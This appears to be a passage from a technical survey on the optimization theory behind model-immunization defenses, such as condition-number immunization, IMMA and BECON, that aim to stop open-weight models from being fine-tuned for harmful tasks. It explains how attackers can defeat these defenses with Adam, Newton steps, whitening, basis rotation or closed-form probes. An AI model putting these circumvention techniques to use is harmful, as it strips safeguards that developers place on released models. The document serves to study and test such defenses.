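Suppose D is the Hessian's diagonal. In the original valley, H̃ is then the identity matrix, and one step reaches the minimum. In the valley rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries are 50.5. Dividing the gradient by them is the same as gradient descent at η = 2/101, the best constant rate, so it again takes about 230 steps. For example, a step from (1, 0) lands at (0, −0.98), almost as far from the minimum as before.

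No other diagonal does better here. For a two-by-two matrix, (κ + 1)²/κ equals the squared sum of the diagonal entries divided by the determinant. If D has entries a and b, that quantity is proportional to (a + b)²/ab, which is smallest when a = b. Full whitening succeeds because it can mix the coordinates. It uses

H^(−1/2) = [ 0.55  −0.45 ]
        [ −0.45  0.55 ]

and H^(−1/2) H H^(−1/2) is the identity, with κ = 1.

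The table counts the steps until the errors along the steep and shallow directions are both at or below 1% of their starting size.

| Method | Valley along the axes | Valley rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 1/100 | 459 | 459 |
| Gradient descent, η = 2/101 | 231 | 231 |
| Momentum, best settings | 45 | 45 |
| Division by the Hessian's diagonal | 1 | 231 |
| Conjugate gradient | 2 | 2 |
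| Newton's method, or full whitening | 1 | 1 |

At best, Sophia and AdaHessian behave as the fourth row describes, so they can undo a defense that rescales individual parameters but not one that couples them.

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which is proportional to the curvature only if the parameters' errors are similar. At (1, 1) the gradient is (100, 1), in proportion to the curvatures. At (1, 100) it is (100, 100), so Adam's first step divides both components by the same amount and κ stays at 100, even though the valley lies along the axes.

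Das, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* how much a slightly modified Adam without momentum can gain on quadratics. For a diagonal Hessian with d parameters, the number of steps scales with the smaller of d and the condition number κ, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability such as 3/4 over random starting points. This is a large gain over gradient descent when d is much smaller than κ. With billions of parameters, κ will usually be smaller, and the theorem then gives Adam no advantage. For Hessians far from diagonal, their bound can be worse than gradient descent's, and Adam was also slower in a numerical test.

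Ordinary data is often uneven in ways that rescaling can fix. *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (Milligan, 2025) gives the example of a small table of used cars listing mileage, price and year. A linear regression on the raw numbers has a condition number of about 100,000, mostly because the columns use different units. Standardizing each column reduces it to about 10.

Neural networks fall somewhere between the two valleys. Podorozhny measured κ before and after Adam's rescaling in six networks trained to represent images or three-dimensional shapes, and found that it fell by factors of 16 to 887. On an artificial function with strongly coupled parameters, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. But Adam's rescaling can reduce κ substantially even when most of the Hessian's weight is off the diagonal. In one of the networks, the diagonal held only 6% of the sum of squared entries,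 yet the rescaling cut κ by a factor of 372. A defender would therefore have to measure κ after the rescaling, and repeat the measurement as training proceeds.

A theorem by van der Sluis, which Podorozhny cites, could be used to rule out all diagonal methods at once. By this theorem, dividing by the Hessian's diagonal gives a condition number within a factor m of the best any diagonal scaling can achieve, where m is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the Hessian. In the two-parameter valley, m is 2. For a large network with a dense Hessian, m could be in the billions, which would make the bound too weak to reassure a defender.

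### Adam and the choice of basis

Rotating the valley did not affect gradient descent, but it greatly affected diagonal rescaling. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) tested how much rotation matters in real networks. They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step, and rotated the step back. A random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed the training of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by 16%. It slowed an image transformer by 96% but hardly affected ResNet-50, an older kind of image network. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not hurt training.

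Adam trained GPT-2 faster in a well-chosen rotated basis than in the standard one. Every 200 steps, Maes and colleagues decomposed each layer's gradient matrix into its singular vectors and ran Adam along those directions. An attacker could do this by rotating the gradients and steps, without altering the downloaded model. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to rewriting the parameters in the new basis and running ordinary Adam there.

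The basis also affects how large a learning rate Adam can use. In the rotated valley, the steep direction is the diagonal along which x and y increase together. If both gradient entries have the same sign, Adam moves each parameter by about η, so together they move about √2 · η along the steep direction. With N parameters whose gradient entries all have the same sign, the distance is about √N · η.

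*Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in image networks, whose convolution kernels are small square grids of weights. In a network for sharpening images, Adam's largest workable learning rate fell roughly as 1/k² for kernels of width k. Storing each kernel as a sum of cosine patterns, which gives its average a parameter of its own, slowed the fall to 1/k and made the largest workable rate 16 times higher at width 17. Both forms describe the same kernels, so the gain came entirely from the choice of basis. A tester who sweeps Adam's learning rate only in the basis of the released weights can therefore miss rates that another basis would allow.

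A defender could try to exploit this by rotating the weights before release, but rotation alone looks like a weak defense. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied rotations that leave a model's outputs unchanged. In each attention head of a transformer, the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't affect the output. LoRA's two small matrices have the same freedom. When Adam trained two such equivalent copies of a transformer, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products differed by 56%. Gradient descent, momentum, Muon and the related optimizer Shampoo all keep equivalent copies equivalent. Although rotation changes the path Adam takes, it doesn't necessarily make training slower, and even the 96% slowdown from a random global rotation is less than a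 factor of two. An attacker could also reverse the rotation or switch to Muon.

### Changes of variables and Newton's method

Newton's method is unaffected by a much larger class of changes, namely every invertible linear one. Suppose the defender rewrites the parameters as θ = Aφ, where A is any invertible matrix, and the attacker trains φ. The gradient becomes Aᵀg and the Hessian becomes AᵀHA. The Newton step in φ is then

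(AᵀHA)⁻¹Aᵀg = A⁻¹H⁻¹g

Multiplying by A to return to θ gives H⁻¹g, the original Newton step. Gradient descent in φ moves θ along AAᵀg, so A acts as a preconditioner that may speed up or slow convergence. A defense that amounts to an invertible linear change of variables can therefore slow gradient descent by any amount without adding any steps to exact Newton.

However, practical second-order methods rarely use the exact inverse. Where curvature is close to zero, H⁻¹ produces very large steps, so users add a damping term and invert H + λI instead. Damping preserves invariance to rotation, because λI is the same in every rotated basis, but it breaks invariance to rescaling. Suppose the defender rescales y so that its curvature drops from 1 to 0.0001. Exact Newton still needs one step. With λ = 1, each step leaves 1/1.0001 of the error in y, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000 steps. An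 attacker who lowers λ to 0.000001 needs only one step. Damping is therefore another setting to sweep, although noisy curvature estimates limit how low it can go.

On a loss that is not quadratic, the Hessian at the current point gives a good step only if it stays roughly the same on the way to the minimum. Chewi states the condition with two numbers, the smallest curvature α at the minimum and a bound γ on how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance. If Newton's method starts within α/(2γ) of the minimum, then

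new error ≤ (γ/α) · (old error)²

With α = 1 and γ = 10, the guarantee covers starting errors up to 0.05. From a starting error of 0.05, the error bounds after the first four steps are 0.025, 0.00625, 0.0004 and 0.0000015. If γ is 1,000 instead, the guarantee covers only starting errors up to 0.0005.

Farther from the minimum, Newton's method can fail even on a simple loss. For f(x) = √(1 + x²), each Newton step turns x into −x³, so the method converges very quickly from 0.5 but jumps from 2 to −8 and then to 512. Gradient descent with η = 1 goes from 2 to 0.02 in three steps. To resist second-order attacks, a defender would have to make the curvature itself change quickly, which stretching the parameters linearly does not do.

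Saddle points are a separate obstacle from poor conditioning. In one of Podorozhny's image-fitting networks, Adam's rescaling reduced κ from 54,000 to 61, but Adam still stalled at a saddle. A second-order method designed to follow downward curvature reached far higher accuracy, but its longest run took 4.8 hours, compared with 70 minutes for Adam's. Comparing optimizers by step count also leaves out the extra compute that second-order steps need. Podorozhny estimates that computing a gradient and one Hessian-vector product together takes about as much compute as two gradients, and a single approximate Newton step may need many such products.

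### Guarantees and lower bounds

A defender needs a lower bound, which is a number of steps below which no method in some class can succeed. Defense papers sometimes instead cite a convergence guarantee, which only gives a number of steps that is always enough.

Zheng and colleagues start from a standard result for gradient descent with a constant learning rate,

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

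where w* is the best solution, and conclude that a larger κ means slower convergence. But the right-hand side is only a ceiling on the error, and raising a ceiling does not raise what is under it. For κ = 100 the inequality guarantees an error of 1% after 917 steps. In the valley, gradient descent at η = 1/100 gets there in 424 steps from (1, 1) and in a single step from (1, 0). Their conclusion does hold for plain gradient descent from a typical starting point, because the exact factor 1 − ηh proves it. It does not carry over to an attacker who preconditions.

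Rosati and colleagues write a guarantee for gradient descent as

k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)²/ε²

where k is the number of steps and ε is the target size of the gradient. The sign ≥ makes this look like a minimum waiting time, but it means that any k at least this large is enough. For the valley, with ε = 0.01, the formula gives 200 million steps, while gradient descent needs 460. Increasing L does not always increase the bound either. If the defender multiplies the whole loss by 1,000, L and the matching target ε both grow by that factor and cancel, just as a change of learning rate would cancel them in practice.

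They also leave adaptive optimizers out of the main analysis because their guaranteed rates are worse than Nesterov's. But a method with a weaker guarantee can still be faster. In the unrotated valley, dividing by the curvatures takes one step, while momentum takes 45. Their measurements are better evidence. In the networks they tested, training took more iterations as they raised the largest singular value of the weights.

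Lower bounds on the number of steps an attacker must take exist, but they cover less than a defender needs. One is easy to prove for the valley. At any constant rate, at least one of the two errors keeps at least 99/101 of its size at each step, so cutting both to 1% of their starting size takes at least 231 steps. That bound holds only for this loss and one narrow family of methods, and it doesn't apply to the two-step schedule above.

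Chewi proves a broader lower bound for methods that move only along combinations of the gradients seen so far, which include gradient descent and momentum. For any κ, there is a quadratic on which all of these methods need a number of steps proportional to √κ. The proof links the parameters in a chain so that each gradient reveals only one more of them, so it requires more parameters than steps. *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains that this restriction is necessary because some methods converge exponentially fast once the number of gradient evaluations exceeds the number of parameters. That exception is irrelevant to training billions of weights but could matter to an attacker who trains one small layer.

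The existence of a hard quadratic also does not show that a particular defended model has a similar loss. Even if it did have such a loss, Newton's method would minimize the quadratic in one step, because it is not limited to combinations of past gradients. An older result by Nemirovsky and Yudin covers every method that uses only loss values and gradients. *On Lower and Upper Bounds for Smooth and Strongly Convex Optimization Problems* (2015) states that each such method is slow on some function, which may depend on the method. A defender instead needs a single released model on which every method is slow.

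These theorems also assume that the method can only query the function's value and gradient, one point at a time. Chewi points out that the difficulty of minimizing a single known function is not a meaningful quantity, because an algorithm could output the answer. Attackers rarely know the answer, but because they have every weight, they can compute second derivatives and study how the defense works before they choose an optimizer. None of these lower bounds applies to an attacker with that much information.

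## Immunization by condition number

In condition-number immunization, the developer reshapes a model's features so that the loss on a harmful task has a narrow valley. Gradient descent then converges slowly on that task but quickly on others. The idea grew out of earlier work on image generators, which used a simulated attack for the same purpose but had no theory of when this should succeed.

### IMMA, the forerunner

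Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that generates images from text. A developer can erase a concept from it, such as a living artist's style, but users can often restore the concept by fine-tuning on a few pictures. Artists can protect their own pictures by adding faint noise that confuses training, but each artist then has to treat every picture. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) instead have the developer make the model itself hard to fine-tune on the concept.

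IMMA nests one optimization problem inside another:

φ* = argmin_φ L(θ, φ)  (the attacker)

max_θ L(θ, φ*)  (the defender)

L is the fine-tuning loss on images of the unwanted concept, φ is the set of parameters the attacker trains, and θ is the set the developer will release. Solving the attacker's problem fully in every round would take too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh take a single gradient step. Each round starts from the previous round's φ, so the simulated attacker accumulates progress. If the attacker and defender train the same weights, the defender copies in the attacker's values before raising the loss. The defender uses Adam and changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the image. When Zheng and Yeh skipped the attacker's problem and only maximized the loss, the model produced poor images after fine-tuning on other concepts too.

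In the main test, Zheng and Yeh started with models that each had one of ten kinds of object erased. A classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3% of generated images before LoRA training and 45.5% after three passes. With IMMA, it recognized the object in only 2.2% after the same training. However, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, a large drop for blocking one concept.

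IMMA was weaker against DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new object by training the network's own weights. For two of ten objects, the immunized model's pictures resembled the target more than the unprotected model's did. Zheng and Yeh also immunized a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, which trains only the representation of a new word, then did the reverse. The sample images suggest that each immunization also protected against the other method. These tests changed which parameters the attacker trained but did not compare optimizers.

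### An attacker who trains one layer

Two years later the same two researchers, now with Bai and Bullins, looked for a precise definition of an immunized model. Zheng and colleagues chose linear probing as the attack. The released model turns an input x into features xᵀθ, where θ is a frozen square matrix, and the attacker fits a linear probe w to them by gradient descent on the squared error

‖Xθw − Y‖²

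where X holds the inputs, one per row, and Y the answers. The table of features is Z = Xθ, so the probe's Hessian ZᵀZ, constant factor aside, becomes

H(θ) = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where K is the covariance of the inputs, up to scale and centering. Write K_H for the harmful data and K_P for the harmless data on which the developer trained the model. A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

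1. κ(θᵀK_Hθ) is much larger than κ(K_H), so the harmful task is harder to learn from the features than from the raw inputs.
2. κ(θᵀK_Pθ) is no larger than κ(K_P), so the harmless task has not become harder.
3. The model still performs well on the harmless task.

Any invertible θ meets the third condition exactly. If w is the best probe on the raw inputs, θ⁻¹w makes the same predictions from the features. But this is also true of the harmful task, so the attacker's best probe is as good as it was before immunization. The defense can only affect how long the attacker takes to find it. In this linear setting, θ is an invertible change of variables, which can slow gradient descent but has no effect on exact Newton steps.

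### How far the two tasks can come apart

The same θ shapes both Hessians, which limits what a defender can do. If K_H is a multiple of K_P, the two Hessians are multiples of each other and have the same condition number for every θ. Any change that slows the attacker then slows ordinary users just as much. K also contains no labels, so two tasks that use the same photographs and differ only in what the probe should predict have identical covariances, and this method cannot separate them.

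Immunization can succeed when the harmless and harmful datasets share their principal directions, ranked in the same order of variance, although Zheng and colleagues argue that it always fails in that case. Suppose the variances along two shared directions are 100 and 1 for the harmless data, and 10 and 1 for the harmful data. The condition numbers κ start at 100 and 10. Let θ divide the variance along the first direction by 1,000. The harmless variances become 0.1 and 1, so κ falls to 10, while the harmful ones become 0.01 and 1, so κ rises to 100. Immunization succeeds here because the relative variances of the two datasets differ. It is impossible when those match as well as the directions.

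A general limit follows from θᵀKθ. Whiten the harmless data, apply the same transformation to the harmful data, and let κ_rel be the condition number of the harmful covariance that results. Then for every invertible θ

κ(θᵀK_Hθ) ≤ κ_rel · κ(θᵀK_Pθ)

In the example, κ_rel is 10, and the chosen θ reaches the limit exactly. Before starting, a developer could compute κ_rel to see whether the two tasks differ enough for immunization to be worth trying.

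Zheng and colleagues base their argument on a formula for the Hessian's singular values. In general, the formula gives the Hessian's diagonal entries in a particular basis, which equal the singular values only if the off-diagonal entries are zero. For example, if θ = I, with the coordinate axes as its singular vectors, and K is the toy Hessian rotated by 45 degrees, the formula gives 50.5 twice. That would mean κ = 1, but the true singular values are 100 and 1. The proof scales the rows of a matrix to length 1 and then treats them as perpendicular, which they may not be. The training method does not depend on the formula, because it computes θᵀKθ directly.

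### Two regularizers and the training loop

A regularizer is an extra term in a loss that favors some property of the solution. For a matrix S with singular values σᵢ, Zheng and colleagues use

R_well(S) = ½σ_max² − (1/2p) Σσᵢ²

R_ill(S) = 1 / [(1/2k) Σσᵢ² − ½σ_min²]

where p is the smaller dimension of S and k is the number of nonzero singular values. R_well, which they take from work by Nenov and colleagues in 2024, is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one. It falls to zero when all the singular values are equal. R_ill is new, and it becomes small when the average squared singular value is far above the smallest. For the toy Hessian, with singular values 100 and 1, R_well is about 2,500 and R_ill about 0.0004.

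Both terms also depend on overall scale, which an attacker can cancel with the learning rate. Multiplying S by 10 divides R_ill by 100 and leaves κ unchanged. R_well helps prevent training from lowering R_ill this way, because scaling up θ to do so enlarges both Hessians and makes R_well 100 times larger.

The defender minimizes

λ_H R_ill(θᵀK_Hθ) + λ_P R_well(θᵀK_Pθ) + L_P(ω, θ)

where L_P is the ordinary loss on the harmless task, ω is that task's own linear layer, and the two λs set the balance. Training starts by computing K_P and K_H, then repeats three steps:

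1. Update ω by a gradient step on the harmless loss.
2. Compute both Hessians from the current θ.
3. Update θ with the gradient of the harmless loss, plus λ_P K_P⁻¹ times the gradient of R_well and λ_H K_H⁻¹ times the gradient of R_ill.

The inverse matrices in step 3 are preconditioners. The gradient of each regularizer with respect to θ starts with a factor of K, and K⁻¹ cancels it. The update from either regularizer then stretches or shrinks its Hessian's singular values without rotating the singular vectors. Zheng and colleagues used this to prove that a small enough step on R_ill alone always raises the harmful condition number, provided that the smallest singular value is unique. They also proved a matching result for R_well. Neither theorem covers the actual update, which adds three gradients that may conflict. The researchers acknowledge that balancing them depends on well-chosen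 λs.

### What the condition numbers did

The first experiment used house sales data with 79 input columns. The harmful task was to predict sale prices in one type of zone, and the harmless task was to predict lot sizes in the others. The second used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The harmful task was to recognize one digit and the harmless task was to recognize another, for all 90 ordered pairs. Zheng and colleagues then tried two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The harmful tasks were to identify a car's model, using the Cars dataset, and the country where a photo was taken, using Country211.

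They summarize each result by the relative immunization ratio, which is the factor by which the harmful κ changed divided by the factor by which the harmless κ changed. The last column below is a theoretical prediction. It is the square root of the harmful factor, because the number of steps that well-tuned momentum needs grows with √κ.

| Model and harmful task | Harmful κ | Harmless κ | Relative ratio | Predicted extra steps with momentum |
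|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | 356 | × 4.3 |
| Linear, MNIST (average) | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | 70 | × 2.5 |
| ResNet18, Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | × 1.5 |
| ResNet18, Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | × 1.8 |
| ViT, Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | × 2.8 |
| ViT, Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | × 4.6 |

The relative ratio makes the defense look stronger than it is. For house prices, the ratio of 356 combines a 19-fold rise in the harmful κ with a 19-fold fall in the harmless one, and only the rise slows an attacker. One comparison method, which optimized the two condition numbers directly, scored 93 although it raised the harmful κ by only 50%. The ratio is still useful for detecting methods that raise the harmless κ as well. R_ill alone raised the harmful κ for house prices 90-fold, but it also raised the harmless κ 72-fold, so it scored only 1.2.

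On MNIST, the full method had a ratio well above 1 for all 90 pairs, while direct optimization failed on 32 of them. IMMA, which does not target condition numbers, succeeded on one pair.

The figures for ResNet18 and the ViT are less certain. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues estimated each condition number from random groups of 100 images and averaged over 20 groups. A group of 100 images can produce at most 100 nonzero singular values, but ResNet18 has 512 features and the ViT has 768. Each estimate therefore leaves out most of the directions in which the probe can move, and the condition number over the full dataset could be quite different. The researchers also used the relative ratio, together with test accuracy, to decide when to stop training.

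Immunizing ResNet18 against Cars lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 62.4%, and immunizing it against Country211 lowered it to 65.0%. Some of this loss may come from the extra training rather than from the change in condition numbers. Applying IMMA to the same network for Cars barely changed either condition number, yet accuracy still fell to 63.6%. The ViT's accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8% for Cars and 83.2% for Country211.

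### Did training slow down?

For the linear house-price model, Zheng and colleagues ran gradient descent with an exact line search, which picks the learning rate that lowers the loss most at each step. Immunization still slowed convergence on the harmful task and sped it up on the harmless one. So a badly chosen fixed rate did not cause the slowdown, and an attacker could not remove it by choosing the best rate one step at a time. This agrees with theory. From the point (0.01, 1) in the toy valley, exact line search picks η = 2/101 at every step, so it does no better than the best constant rate. A schedule that plans several steps together can be faster, but the experiment did not test one.

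The test measured the distance from the probe's weights to the best ones, as a share of the starting distance. This can exaggerate the protection, because an attacker wants to lower the loss, which depends on θw, and the defense has changed the units of w. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the best weights on them are (1, 1), and θ shrinks the second feature to a tenth. The best probe is now (1, 10). A probe that starts at zero with η = 1 learns the first weight in one step and barely moves the second. Its squared distance from the best weights is then still 97% of the original, but the loss has fallen by 51%.

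For the two networks, the researchers instead plotted test accuracy on Cars while they trained the probe by gradient descent, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. The immunized networks had the lowest accuracy of all the methods compared, which is evidence that immunization slows training under gradient descent.

### Choices the tests left out

The attacker never used momentum, Adam or a second-order method in these experiments. The paper's appendix mentions Adam and Nesterov momentum only as optimizers that the defender used for immunization.

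An attacker who fits a linear probe with squared error does not need an optimizer at all. The best weights have a closed form:

w = (θᵀKθ)⁻¹ θᵀXᵀY

This means solving a system of 79 equations for the house-price model and 768 for the ViT, which a laptop can do in about a second. Classification normally uses a different loss, but a least-squares fit to the class labels is a common substitute. The defender's code solves a similar linear system at every training step to apply K⁻¹. In double precision, rounding error would rule out a direct solution only if κ came near 10¹⁶. So in the setting that the theory describes most exactly, the defense delays only attackers who use an iterative method.

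The third omission is training beyond the probe. Someone who downloads the weights can also train θ, and the Hessian then includes all these parameters and changes during training. A high κ for the probe alone gives no guarantee about this larger problem. Zheng and colleagues changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of the ViT, so the earlier layers produce the same features as in the unprotected network, and an attacker could attach a probe there instead.

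### From a probe to a language model

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to the language model Llama-2-7B and compared it with their own defense, BECON. They fine-tuned each model on an ordinary task with some harmful examples mixed in, using LoRA and AdamW. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged after fine-tuning.

| Preparation before the attack | Movie reviews | News topics | School math |
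|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted | 38.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Full BECON | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The adapted method gave no protection on any of the three tasks. The comparison cannot show why, because the attack broke several of the original assumptions at once. It used an adaptive optimizer, trained weights throughout the network and minimized a different loss.

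BECON argues that a large condition number is not enough, since a model can still learn quickly where the harmful loss is steep. One of its terms therefore penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a single step of fixed length ρ along the gradient g. For small ρ that drop is about ρ‖g‖, so the term flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. To avoid computing the Hessian, the condition-number terms split each batch of harmful examples into small groups, compute a gradient for each group, and lengthen the longest gradient while shortening the shortest.

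The condition-number terms alone did almost as well as the full method on two of the three tasks, but κ probably does not explain this. A batch of 16 examples in groups of four gives only four gradients, so the curvature estimate behind these terms has at most four nonzero singular values, in a model with millions of trainable LoRA parameters. Shrinking the shortest gradient also directly flattens part of the harmful loss. BECON's theory assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, where small gradients mean small steps. AdamW, the optimizer in these tests, rescales small gradients, so the theory does not explain BECON's success against it.

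## Whitened features and altered training data

The condition-number defense makes a network's features uneven, which slows gradient descent on a linear probe. An attacker who has the network can compute these features and even them out before training the probe.

### Why whitening cancels the defense on paper

As before, Z = Xθ is the table of immunized features for the harmful data, and the probe's Hessian is H = ZᵀZ = θᵀKθ. Leaving aside the subtraction of means, the attacker computes H and trains the probe on

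Z̃ = ZH^(−1/2)

instead of Z. The Hessian of the new problem is

Z̃ᵀZ̃ = H^(−1/2) H H^(−1/2) = I

and its condition number is 1, however large κ(H) was. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is w̃ − Z̃ᵀY. One step of gradient descent at η = 1 then lands on the best probe, w̃ = Z̃ᵀY, from any starting point. Multiplying this probe by H^(−1/2) gives H⁻¹ZᵀY, the closed-form solution for the original features.

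The defender's choice of θ also drops out. When θ and K are invertible,

θH^(−1/2) = K^(−1/2)Q

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The whitened features are therefore XK^(−1/2)Q, which is what the attacker would get by whitening the raw inputs and rotating the result. Since rotation doesn't affect gradient descent, every invertible θ leaves the attacker with the same problem. The best attainable loss is unchanged too, so θ can only slow solvers that are sensitive to the scale of the features.

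Whitening is an old way to speed up training. *On Data Preconditioning for Regularized Loss Minimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2014) studies a closely related method and gives conditions on the data and the loss under which that method lowers the condition number. It also proposes computing the transformation from a random sample to save time.

With squared error, an attacker can use the closed-form solution, so whitening adds nothing. Whitening is more useful for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which has no closed-form solution. At the start of training, when the probe gives every class the same probability, the cross-entropy Hessian is built from ZᵀZ, so whitening evens out the curvature across feature directions. The curvature later becomes somewhat uneven again because examples that the probe classifies confidently contribute less to it.

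### Where whitening falls short

Whitening divides the data along each direction by √λ, where λ is the variance in that direction. This scales signal and noise equally within a direction, but a low-variance direction that is mostly noise then counts as much in training as the informative ones. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens especially when there are many features relative to the number of examples, because the estimated covariance is then nearly singular. They use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before the division.

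The simplest form of shrinkage adds a constant ε to every variance before the division. Like damping in Newton's method, this leaves learning slow in the directions with the lowest variance. With ε = 1, variances of 100 and 0.01 become 0.99 and 0.0099, which still differ by a factor of 100.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether whitening could stop probes from relying on misleading cues, such as the background in photographs of birds. They used features from ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model. On the bird photographs, whitening raised accuracy for the group of images with the lowest accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed features. Accuracy for that group was also 23.6 points higher than with standardization, which leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening made no significant difference on a language task. The tests show that whitening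 is practical on deep features, but they don't measure how much of a defense it would remove, because these networks were not immunized.

An attacker who whitens features also needs enough data. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that when there are no more examples than features, whitening removes all information about which training examples resemble each other. The model can then handle new inputs only by interpolating between training examples. They expect it to do this poorly, but expect whitening to do little harm when examples far outnumber features. ResNet18 has 512 features, so whitening could hurt an attacker with a few hundred images but should do little harm to one with many thousands.

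Rounding also limits whitening. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and half precision about three. If a feature direction is so faint that its contribution falls below the last digit, whitening only magnifies the rounding error. This happens when the features' largest singular value is roughly 17 million times the smallest in single precision, or 2,000 times in half precision. κ(H) is the square of that ratio, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ in single precision and 4 million in half precision. The full method of Zheng and colleagues raised the harmful condition number by a factor of 21 at most, which increases the ratio less than fivefold. An attacker can also run the downloaded network in higher precision, although this cannot restore digits that the defender lost when storing the weights.

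Whitening cannot restore a direction that θ maps to exactly zero, because that direction has no variance to rescale, and no probe on these features can use it. A defender who zeroed out a direction would remove information instead of slowing its use. However, harmless tasks would lose the same direction, and the attacker might still find it in an earlier layer.

The argument also depends on the features staying fixed. If the attacker trains the network beneath the probe, the features change and the original whitening no longer fits them. Preconditioning can then change what the network learns as well as how fast. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) found in experiments that preconditioning steers learning toward different directions of the data. This helped on shifted test data when those directions carried the features that stayed reliable. So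 an attacker who preconditions a whole network may get a different model, which could be better or worse at the harmful task.

### Four defenses against unexpected attackers

The broadest test of immunization so far appeared in November 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, changed one part of the attack at a time and measured how much protection remained. They tested four defenses:

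- Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method, on ResNet18
- IMMA, which trains an image generator against a simulated attacker, on Stable Diffusion
- MIMA, a version of IMMA that protects against several concepts at once, also on Stable Diffusion
- CLAMP, a 2026 method meant to hold up over thousands of fine-tuning steps, on both networks and on three small language models.

The classification experiments used four "harmful" tasks, which stand in for skills that a developer wants to withhold but are harmless in themselves: Stanford Cars and VMMRdb-196 (196 types of vehicle each), Food-101 (101 dishes) and Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower). The attacker froze the network and trained a linear probe for 50 passes over the data. For image generation, the attacker used LoRA to teach Stable Diffusion the style of one of five artists from 20 pictures.

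Their main measure is the similarity gap ratio, or SGR, which IMMA's developers introduced:

SGR = 100 × (U₀ − U₁)/U₀

U₀ is the attacker's result starting from the undefended model, and U₁ is the result starting from the immunized one. U is accuracy for classifiers and similarity to reference pictures for image generators. An SGR of 0 means no protection, and a negative value means the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the undefended one. Li and colleagues average the ratio over five points between the 10th and 50th pass, so it partly measures how fast the model learns the harmful task.

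### Changing only the optimizer

Li and colleagues attacked Zheng and colleagues' defense with Adam, which Zheng and colleagues never did. The table gives Li and colleagues' average probe accuracies in percent. The SGD attacker used the best learning rate for each dataset, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the difference.

| Dataset | SGD, undefended | SGD, immunized | Adam, undefended | Adam, immunized |
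|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3 | 22.7 | 35.6 | 30.4 |
| Food-101 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 48.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 15.6 |

On all four datasets, the immunized network did better with Adam than the undefended network did with SGD, so an attacker who switches to Adam more than offsets the defense. The immunized network still did worse than the undefended one when both used Adam. Switching both networks from SGD to Adam narrowed the gap only from 5.6 points to 5.2 on Stanford Cars, but from 4.0 points to 0.7 on Flowers-102.

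This is roughly what the theory of diagonal rescaling predicts. Adam can correct for features of different sizes but not for correlations between them, so it should remove only some of the slowdown. Whitening the features would test this explanation directly, because it removes both the size differences and the correlations, but Li and colleagues altered the training images instead.

Even SGD overcame the defense on Flowers-102. By the 50th pass, the probe reached 78.7% on the immunized network, compared with 78.1% on the undefended one. The positive SGR for this dataset came from slower progress earlier in training. On Stanford Cars and VMMRdb-196, the immunized network was still four to five points behind at the 50th pass.

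The defender's choice of data also affected the results. Zheng and colleagues immunized their networks on real images of the harmful task, which a developer may not have. When Li and colleagues immunized with synthetic images made from the class names, the SGR fell from 21 to 7 on Stanford Cars, from 36 to 6 on VMMRdb-196 and from 6 to −5 on Flowers-102.

### Spreading the features with altered images

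Li and colleagues measured how evenly features spread over directions with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1 it is 101²/(100² + 1²), or about 1.02, so the features effectively occupy one direction. For eigenvalues of 1 and 1 it is 2²/2 = 2. Rescaling all the features leaves it unchanged.

A higher participation ratio does not guarantee a lower condition number, because the participation ratio depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while the condition number depends on the largest and the smallest. For example, if 511 eigenvalues equal 1 and the last is 0.0001, the participation ratio is about 511 but the condition number is 10,000.

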